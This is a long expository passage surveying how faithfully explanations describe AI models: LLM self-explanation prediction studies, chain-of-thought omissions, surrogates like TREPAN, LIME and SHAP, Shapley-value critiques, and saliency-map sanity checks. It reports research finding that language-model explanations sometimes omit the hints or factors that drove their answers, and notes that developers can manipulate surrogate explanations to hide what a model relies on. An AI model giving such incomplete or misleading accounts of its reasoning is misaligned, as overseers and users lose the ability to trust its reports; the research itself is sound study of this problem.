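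Across two models and four tasks, none of the seven tests consistently beat 0.50, the score expected from guessing. This was partly because some tests give only a pass or a fail, so when a faithful and an unfaithful explanation get the same verdict, the test hasn't ranked the faithful one higher. Versions with graded scores did better. Planting the facts also did not always work, especially in a task about analogies, so some of the low scores may not reflect flaws in the tests.

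### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation correctly describes what a model responds to, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with a normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third of the possible improvement.

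Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of similar questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as readers and predicted the answers of 18 models. The explanations improved these predictions by 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote them. But all five readers predicted wrongly after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

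To test how much of the gain depends on a model explaining itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But most of the gain remained even when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original model's reasoning. Similarly, RIETO could justify a lathe plan without knowing who had made it. A high score on a prediction test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside the model.

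The score also depends on the reader and the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker language model but only 0.15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more answers unaided. The size of the improvement also varied with how they constructed the follow-up questions.

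### Disagreement and omission

Different faithfulness tests often give different results for the same explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two tests disagreed on an average of 48% of cases from a question-answering dataset. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the tests check different things. A chain of thought can affect a model's answer and still omit an important cause. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the chains that failed one test because they omitted a hint passed another that checked whether the written steps affected the answer.

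This bears on their argument, described earlier, that an omission may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tried to distinguish the two by sampling many explanations for the same question. If a model leaves out a cause because it is summarizing, some of the other samples should include it. When the cause was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples. When the cause was a hint in the question's formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference for the smaller models.

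Zaman and Srivastava accept that this method can't settle individual cases. But they argue that it does more than pick out the occasional good explanation, because chance alone would not produce such different patterns for different hints. Even so, a user normally sees only one explanation, which may omit the cause.

Comparing what an explanation includes with what it omits helps test its faithfulness. In a medical question from Matton and colleagues' study, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). Brevity could explain an omission, but not why the explanations left out the strongest influence and included weaker ones. These explanations are misleading, and they would be false if they also said that nothing else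 affected the answer.

### One recommendation, three explanations

Suppose the garage program from the previous section has a single rule: recommend a new fuel filter if the engine splutters and a test has cleared the ignition. The customer's form also records the car's mileage and where the driver last bought petrol, but the program ignores both. It recommends a new filter for one car, and the driver could receive any of these explanations:

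- **Rule trace:** the engine splutters and the ignition test found no fault.
- **Textbook reconstruction:** a clogged filter starves the engine of petrol and makes it splutter, and filters often clog at this mileage.
- **Invented reason:** the driver last bought petrol at a station that sells dirty fuel.

| Test | Rule trace | Textbook reconstruction | Invented reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the facts it names: does the recommendation change? | Pass | Pass | Fail |
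| Keep only those facts: does the recommendation stay the same? | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Change the ignition result: does the explanation name this cause? | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Compare it with the program's known rule | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| Use it to predict advice for similar cars | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| Could it convince the driver? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reconstruction passes the first test because it mentions the spluttering. Deleting the mileage alone would have no effect. The reconstruction would help a reader predict the advice for a car that runs smoothly, but not for a spluttering car with faulty ignition. It is the only one of the three that explains how a clogged filter causes the problem, but this doesn't improve its result on any of the faithfulness tests.

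The last row shows why a person's approval measures only plausibility. All three explanations may fit what the driver knows about cars, and the driver can't see the program's rule. A mechanic would know more about filters but couldn't see the rule either.

Experiments on learned models support the same conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty compared highlighted words with the words people had marked as good reasons for the answer. On about 400 examples for each of three models, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate, though a weak relationship could have gone undetected. In *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), one model's explanation of a medical answer scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. The plausibility score depended partly on how closely the explanation matched an expert's, which contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

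Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed what the model used.

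Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring explanations by their agreement with human answers, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A faithful explanation of a mistake may have to include a bad reason, such as the hour of the blood test in the hospital example.

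## Surrogates: explaining a model by an imitation of it

A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to a complex model's answers and show in its place. The complex model still makes the decisions, while the reader sees a few rules, a small decision tree or a short list of scores. One early version came from a 1980s expert system that learned from examples but still presented its explanations as rules.

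### Rules from a network that has none

Getting rules from human experts was the slowest and most expensive part of building an expert system. Stephen Gallant avoided it by training a small neural network on examples. *Connectionist expert system* (Alpaslan and Tolun, 1994) describes his package as one program that built the network and another that used it to draw conclusions. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987), Gallant was amused that his system, MACIE, justified its conclusions with if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base".

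What the knowledge base did contain was a table of weights. Gallant (1988), in *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent, illustrates the arithmetic with an invented disease called inflamed plethorus. A fact counts as 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The weights are 2 for a moderate fever, −2 for being overweight and 2 for a high white cell count, and a positive total means that the patient has the disease. For a patient with a fever who is not overweight, the total is

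2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4.

The white cell count can change this by only 2 in either direction, so the program can reach its conclusion without asking for it.

The same arithmetic supports the rule "if the patient has a moderate fever and is not overweight, conclude inflamed plethorus." The rule holds for every patient the network could be given. But if the white cell count is also known to be high, the total comes to 6. Any two of the three facts are then enough to settle the answer, so three different rules are equally correct. An explanation that gives only one of them leaves out a fact that counted as much as the two it names. MYCIN didn't have this problem, because it printed the rule it had applied.

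A rule that is true of the network can also mislead people about the world. Gallant trained another network to diagnose faults in an imaginary lemonade factory. He judged it 20 times as important to detect a hydrogen problem as to recognize normal operation, so he gave the learning program 20 copies of the hydrogen example. An engineer who used a rule from this network to estimate the chance of a leak would overestimate it. MYCIN's rule about *Pseudomonas* in burns had the same drawback.

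### From rules to trees

Researchers then looked for rules that describe a whole network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, shows what makes such a rule correct, using an example with five yes-or-no inputs. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the output is "yes" if the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. One correct rule is that the output is "yes" if inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false. Inputs 1 and 2 contribute 10, and inputs 3 and 4 can't lower the total. Without the condition on input 5, the rule would be wrong because the total could fall to 6.

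Three rules of this type describe the example completely. Larger networks are much harder to describe, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. With 20 inputs, there are about 3.5 billion possible rules. Craven describes the trade-offs researchers made to shorten the search. A method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 could accept rules that the network did not follow. A later method by Gallant calculated the range of values that each part of the network could take. It accepted only correct rules, but could include unnecessary conditions in them. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun developed a version that also worked backwards from the output, which let it confirm rules that Gallant's method missed.

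By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to survey. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to produce explanations. *Understanding the data*, an online tutorial that draws on the survey, lists the qualities on which the methods differ, including the accuracy of the rules, how well they match the network, and "translucency", which concerns whether a method analyzes the network's individual units.

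TREPAN, the best-known method of the period, ignores the network's individual units and uses the network only as a source of answers (Craven and Shavlik, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, 1996). It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. It first labels the training cases with the network's answers, so the tree learns to imitate the network, mistakes included. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. If too few training cases reach that point in the tree, it generates more and runs the network on them. A question can combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present.

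TREPAN extends the tree where it can gain the most agreement with the network. It ranks the possible places by

share of cases that reach this point × (1 − output agreement at this point).

In the experiments, the tree could have at most 15 questions. Craven and Shavlik scored each tree by its output agreement, the percentage of test cases in which the tree and the network gave the same answer. They also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard method.

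| Task | Network correct | Ordinary tree correct | TREPAN tree correct | Output agreement between TREPAN tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik concluded that the trees closely approximated the networks. They also wanted users to understand how a learning system arrives at its decisions, which the score doesn't measure. They say TREPAN could also be used on other opaque systems, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with stored ones. If a network and a nearest-neighbour classifier always gave the same answers, TREPAN would have no basis for explaining them differently, even though they work in different ways.

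### A 95% match on the wrong feature

The earlier hospital example shows how far output agreement can be from faithfulness. Suppose the hospital's model decides 1,000 cases using only feature A, whether staff drew the patient's blood at night. It predicts intensive care if they did. Feature B is whether the patient has a fever. The model ignores B, but B matches A in 950 cases:

| | Fever | No fever |
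|---|---|---|
| Blood drawn at night | 475 | 25 |
| Blood drawn by day | 25 | 475 |

The hospital asks for a surrogate, and the surrogate's designers leave out the hour of the blood test because it looks like an administrative detail. Their surrogate is the rule that patients with a fever will need intensive care. It gives the same answer as the model in 950 of the 1,000 cases, an output agreement of 95%, which is higher than TREPAN achieved on three of its four tasks. But it gives the wrong cause for the model's answer in all 1,000 cases, including the 950 where the two agree.

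The 50 disagreements are the most informative cases because they are the only ones where the hour and the fever point to different answers. The surrogate gets all 50 wrong, but an average over 1,000 cases hides this. If the hospital moves all its blood tests to the night, the model will predict intensive care for everyone. The surrogate will still predict it only for patients with a fever, so if half of the patients have one, output agreement will drop to 50%.

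A surrogate with a high agreement score can still help predict the model's answers, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. Finding which feature causes those answers requires changing one feature while holding the other constant. TREPAN partly does this when it makes up cases, because it picks each feature's value separately, which breaks up pairs that normally occur together. But Craven and Shavlik calculated the published scores on ordinary test cases, where those pairs remain intact.

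### LIME: imitating a model near one case

A small tree can't follow a large network everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set a more modest goal, which was to imitate the model only in the neighbourhood of the case that a user asks about. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
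2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a picture, LIME turns the removed patches grey.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Choose a small number of parts, such as ten, and fit a linear model to the outputs. This gives each part a number, and the prediction for a copy is the sum of the numbers for the parts it still contains.

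The explanation is the simple model *g* that minimizes

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the original model, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in this case rules out any explanation with more than the permitted number of parts. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f*:

L = the sum, over all copies *z*, of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The weight π(*z*) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

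LIME still scores an explanation by its agreement with the model, but on altered inputs, which gives much better evidence about causes. If LIME removed the fever from a hospital record and left the hour alone, the model's output would stay the same, so the fever would get a number close to zero. Even if the designers had left the hour off the list of parts, LIME would show that nothing on the list had much effect, which would at least warn the doctor that something was missing.

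Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction used. LIME found more than 90% of these features on average, but this measure doesn't count the unused features it also listed. Each explanation could list ten features, and the models used at most ten, so an explanation could include every feature the model used along with some it didn't.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from husky dogs. They used 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies, and the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever it found snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 people, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which highlighted the background. A merely plausible explanation would have highlighted the animal's face. After people saw LIME's explanations,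 the number who trusted the classifier rightly fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

LIME can't express some causes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The colour is spread over the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label. A linear explanation also fails when parts matter only in combination. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 1 if it contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. There are four possible copies: both words, either word alone, and neither. If LIME weighted them equally, the best linear fit would be

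*g* = −0.25 + 0.5 (if "not" is present) + 0.5 (if "bad" is present).

The surrogate predicts 0.75 for the full phrase and 0.25 for "bad" alone, which the model scores at 0. A reader would conclude that the model treats "bad" as praise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation in such cases. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which would reveal the poor fit here. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainties, so users shouldn't treat the numbers as exact.

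### SHAP: averaging over every order

MYCIN's running totals gave a rule more or less credit depending on when it ran. In the earlier example, the stronger rule raised the total by 0.80 or 0.56, and the weaker one by 0.30 or 0.06. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, by averaging each player's contribution over every possible order. For the two rules, this gives

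(0.80 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.68 and (0.30 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.18.

These Shapley values add up to the final total of 0.86, and they don't depend on how somebody numbered the rules.

For any number of features *M*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = the sum, over every set *S* of the other features, of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the payoff with only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 20 features, there are more than 500,000 sets to consider for each feature, so software usually estimates the result.

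Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to learned models in a method called SHAP. They define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output when the features in *S* are fixed at their values in this case and the others are unknown. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form with three properties: the scores and a starting value add up to the model's output; a feature missing from the input gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score doesn't fall.

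SHAP is also a surrogate method. Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as an "interpretable approximation of the original model", and they show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and weights the perturbed copies of the input by a particular formula. SHAP's scores are guaranteed to add up to the model's output only for the case being explained, and many wrong sets of scores would add up to the same number.

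The scores also depend on how SHAP fills in the unknown features. For example, a hospital patient has a fever and had blood drawn at night. The model outputs 1 for intensive care and 0 otherwise, and it still uses only the hour. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging the model's output over patients who share the known features. To simplify the calculation, they also allow the features to be treated as independent, as if the fever gave no information about the hour.

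| | Average over patients who share the known features | Features treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average output, only the fever known | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average output, only the hour known | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average output, both known | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Score for the hour** | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| **Score for the fever** | 0.225 | 0 |

In the first column, the score for the fever is half of (0.95 − 0.50) plus half of (1.00 − 1.00), or 0.225. Fever gets 45% of the credit for a decision in which it played no part, because it predicts the hour well. The shortcut gives the faithful answer here, but like the deletion tests described earlier, it may run the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur.

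### Scores for features that could not matter

Some problems remain even if we treat the features as independent. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three independent yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is "no", the output is whatever feature 3 is. Suppose the three features are "yes", "no" and "yes", so the output is "no". Since feature 1 is "yes", feature 3 doesn't affect the output, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

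Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that would guarantee the output. By this definition, a relevant feature can also score zero, as feature 1 does when all three features in their example are "yes". This case is less convincing than the other, because changing feature 1 alone would not change the output.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simpler example that is harder to dismiss. Its model has two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0. In the case to be explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, and changing feature 2 would not affect it.

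The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1.25 with feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore:

- **Feature 1:** ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0
- **Feature 2:** ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Feature 1 raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its effects cancel out. A user who ranked the features by score would choose the feature that had no effect on the answer over the one that determined it.

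*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that such problems are fairly common in models of this type.

The SHAP software adds estimation errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values on 3,200 cases from six public data sets. The software ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 cases. A single swapped pair counts as a failure by this measure, but about 30% of the cases had more than eight pairs in the wrong order.

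Defenders of SHAP can object that the critics rely on toy models and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), one of the critics' own reports, discusses both objections. It answers the first by noting that nobody can realistically compute exact Shapley values for many of the complex models used in practice. It also reports misleading scores in some publicly available classifiers. The difficulty of exact computation explains why the critics used small examples, but it also means nobody knows how often large models have the problem.

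A stronger defence is that the scores are correct answers to a different question. In the two-feature example, they divide the gap between this output and the average output of 0.75 across the features, and 0 and 0.25 are the correct shares by definition. But a person who asks why a model reached a decision usually wants to know what made the difference in this case, and few users will know that SHAP measures something else.

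The critics have since moved from rejecting Shapley values to repairing them. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought a repaired definition was unlikely to be quick to compute, even for one fairly simple class of models. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, proposed a new definition of SHAP scores and a practical way to estimate them. Létoffé and colleagues explain that the repair keeps Shapley's formula but now bases the payoff *v*(*S*) on whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the output. For instance, a set could get 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 would then score 1 and feature 2 would score 0. In April 2026 they still described the original SHAP as ubiquitous.

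### When the imitation is all the user sees

Surrogates resemble the reconstructive explanations of the expert-system era, such as REX's, because both explain a decision through a different process from the one that made it. But a surrogate has to match the model's answers on many inputs, and it has none of the textbook knowledge that RIETO used to explain lathe plans. LIME could show that the husky classifier responded to snow, but not that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

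An unfaithful surrogate is therefore harder to defend than RIETO. RIETO's reasons could at least serve as a second opinion on the plan. A surrogate can't provide one, because it learns to copy the model's answers, including the mistakes. If it is also wrong about what the model relied on, the user has gained very little.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions in fields like criminal justice and medicine. She reasoned that an imitation can't match the original model perfectly, because it would then be the original model, and nobody would need both. If the imitation is wrong 10% of the time, users can't fully trust any explanation it gives. She added that even a very close imitation might use completely different features, as the fever rule does in the hospital example.

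Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that the simple model handled age incorrectly, so race might have compensated for that error even if COMPAS itself did not depend on race in that way. She recommended using an interpretable model to make the decisions in the first place.

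Craven and Shavlik's results give this some support. Their heart-disease tree was correct in 81.8% of cases, against 84.5% for the network. If a hospital made its decisions with the tree, the tree would explain every one of them faithfully. But the hospital would get about 27 more diagnoses wrong per 1,000 patients, which is a serious objection when the stakes are high. The tree was this accurate only because it had learned from the network. The ordinary tree, trained directly on the data, was correct in 71.0% of cases.

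Rudin's argument is weaker against people who use a surrogate to look for faults. The people who discovered that the husky classifier relied on snow could use explanations that were sometimes wrong, as long as they pointed to a likely fault that a developer could then check by changing the background of a photograph. A doctor who has to act on one explanation for one patient usually can't make such a check.

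People outside the organization that runs a model often have no alternative to a surrogate. A defendant or a journalist can't replace COMPAS with an interpretable model, and if the company keeps its formula secret, an imitation may be the best evidence they can get. But developers can manipulate surrogate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

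## Saliency maps: highlighting that may not follow the model

LIME and SHAP can work from a model's outputs alone. Someone who also has the weights can calculate a feature attribution from the network itself. For a photograph, the usual result is a saliency map, a picture of the same size whose brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most. Experiments since 2018 have found that some of these maps hardly depend on what the network learned, even though they are calculated from the network and so seem closer to a rule trace than a surrogate does.

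### How the maps work

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. Let *S* be the score for one label, such as "bird", and *x* the list of pixel values. The simplest map is the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

The gradient gives each pixel the rate at which the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. If the model were *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient would be 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the picture. Software computes it by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through the layers.

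Guided backpropagation changes one step of this procedure. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through the active units and stops it at the others. Guided backpropagation also stops every negative gradient at these units. The resulting maps look cleaner and show objects in fine detail, but they no longer give the rate at which the score would change.

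Integrated gradients deals with a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a score rises with a feature until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient is 0, even though the feature is the only reason the score isn't 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the actual input:

IG(*x*) = (*x* − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*S*(x̄ + α(*x* − x̄)) / ∂*x* ] dα

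Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. For a whole picture, the pixels' attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the picture and the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that is black in both the picture and the baseline gets 0, even if the model relies on its being black.

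The experiments also often use SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of a picture. Grad-CAM uses gradients at one of the network's last layers to produce a coarse map of regions.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. Along the way, they compared the new maps with the originals. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognized handwritten digits or clothing.

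The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when the network had no learned weights left. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's scores by those of guided backpropagation.

Randomizing the model's top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. But the maps still looked similar to the originals when they showed absolute values, which is a common way to display them. The shape of a bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization.

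In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. The networks memorized more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit remained visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

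### Why an edge map looks right

An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using only the picture and no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked much like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how a map can highlight edges even when the model's weights are random. Its example is a small network that passes one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to 0 and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel give a positive result. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the picture itself also appears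 in the map.

Someone who sees a bird in a photograph expects the model to have used the bird. An edge detector highlights roughly what that viewer would have chosen, because the bird's outline, eye and beak have sharp edges and a clear sky has none. The viewer may then take the match as evidence about the model. In the husky experiment described earlier, an edge map of a dog against smooth snow would have highlighted the dog and hidden the fault.

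Some researchers score a saliency map by whether its highlighting falls on the object. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that maps of larger models don't reliably score higher. This kind of scoring assumes that the model should have used the object, so a map that correctly showed what the husky classifier used would score low.

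### Objections to the checks

Adebayo and colleagues' choice of pictures may have influenced their results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network responds mostly to the digit. A map that highlights the digit may therefore be correct for both the trained and the untrained network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which the maps from trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. It also passed the check when the task was to detect that the bottom half of a digit was missing. So guided backpropagation does respond to the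 weights in some settings, but you still can't tell from its map of an ordinary photograph of a single object whether the network has learned anything.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the check to rank methods. A method scores well if its maps change when the model is randomized, and two maps of pure noise differ almost completely. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so gradient maps may score well partly for that reason.

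Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing a network from the top leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, it can't affect the upper layers, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. They also randomized one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. The network's scores for 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed only a little.

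They compared the randomization check with a deletion test, which replaced the most highlighted patches in 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. Replacing the patches chosen by guided backpropagation changed the output much more than replacing those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomization check, yet it did better on the deletion test than methods that had passed the check.

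Both groups of critics agree that a method for explaining a model must depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would use the check only to establish whether randomization has any effect on a map. Their point about intact layers doesn't apply to the last stage of the original experiment, when no learned layer remained, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies there.

Researchers still use the check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of faithfulness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as necessary but not sufficient. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look like edge maps. After full randomization, their correlation with the original maps was only 0.278 and the highlighted regions hardly overlapped, so a map that looks like an edge map may still depend on the model. In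 *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, one method's maps remained about 99% similar, but the test randomized only the last three layers, so Binder and colleagues' objection applies to it.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests produce pictures unlike those the network trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by retraining. They used a saliency map to rank the pixels in each training and test picture, and replaced the top share with an average colour. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, five times for each setting. The better a map is at finding informative pixels, the more accuracy the new network should lose.

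Replacing 90% of the pixels at random reduced the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. The table shows the accuracy after replacing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower accuracy is better for the method.

| Ranking method | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
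| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

The three basic maps did worse than random choice and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps of 15 noisy copies before averaging them, did far better.

These scores may not measure faithfulness, however, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the map and can learn to use other features. If the hospital in the earlier example retrained its model without the hour of the blood test, the new model could use fever and might lose little accuracy. That small loss would then count against a map that had correctly shown the original model's use of the hour. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

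The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, but in the 2026 version of their paper it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also removed 90% of each bird photograph without using a map. Networks retrained on these photographs reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 5% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

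Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so part of its advantage on the retraining test may come from the compact shape of the areas it highlights. The test's results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of whether a map is faithful.

### Pictures with a known cause

Zhou and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by planting a feature that the networks had to use. They gave photographs of birds random labels, so the birds themselves did not predict the label. They then altered only the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of an area. A network could beat chance only by detecting the alteration.

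They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map for these networks should put nearly all its score in the altered area. This also holds for the same area in unaltered pictures, because a network may base its decision on the watermark's absence.

None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP was the best, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average it put 69% of its score in the right area, compared with about 40% for a random map, since that area covered 40% of the picture. SHAP worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, which people most need help with. The methods also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

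This measure is strict because weak scores spread over a large background can add up to a substantial share, even if a viewer would notice the watermark first. Still, Zhou and colleagues knew what the networks relied on, so their results are more informative about faithfulness than the retraining scores. They recommend that developers try a method on a model whose behavior has a known cause before using it on one where the cause is unknown.

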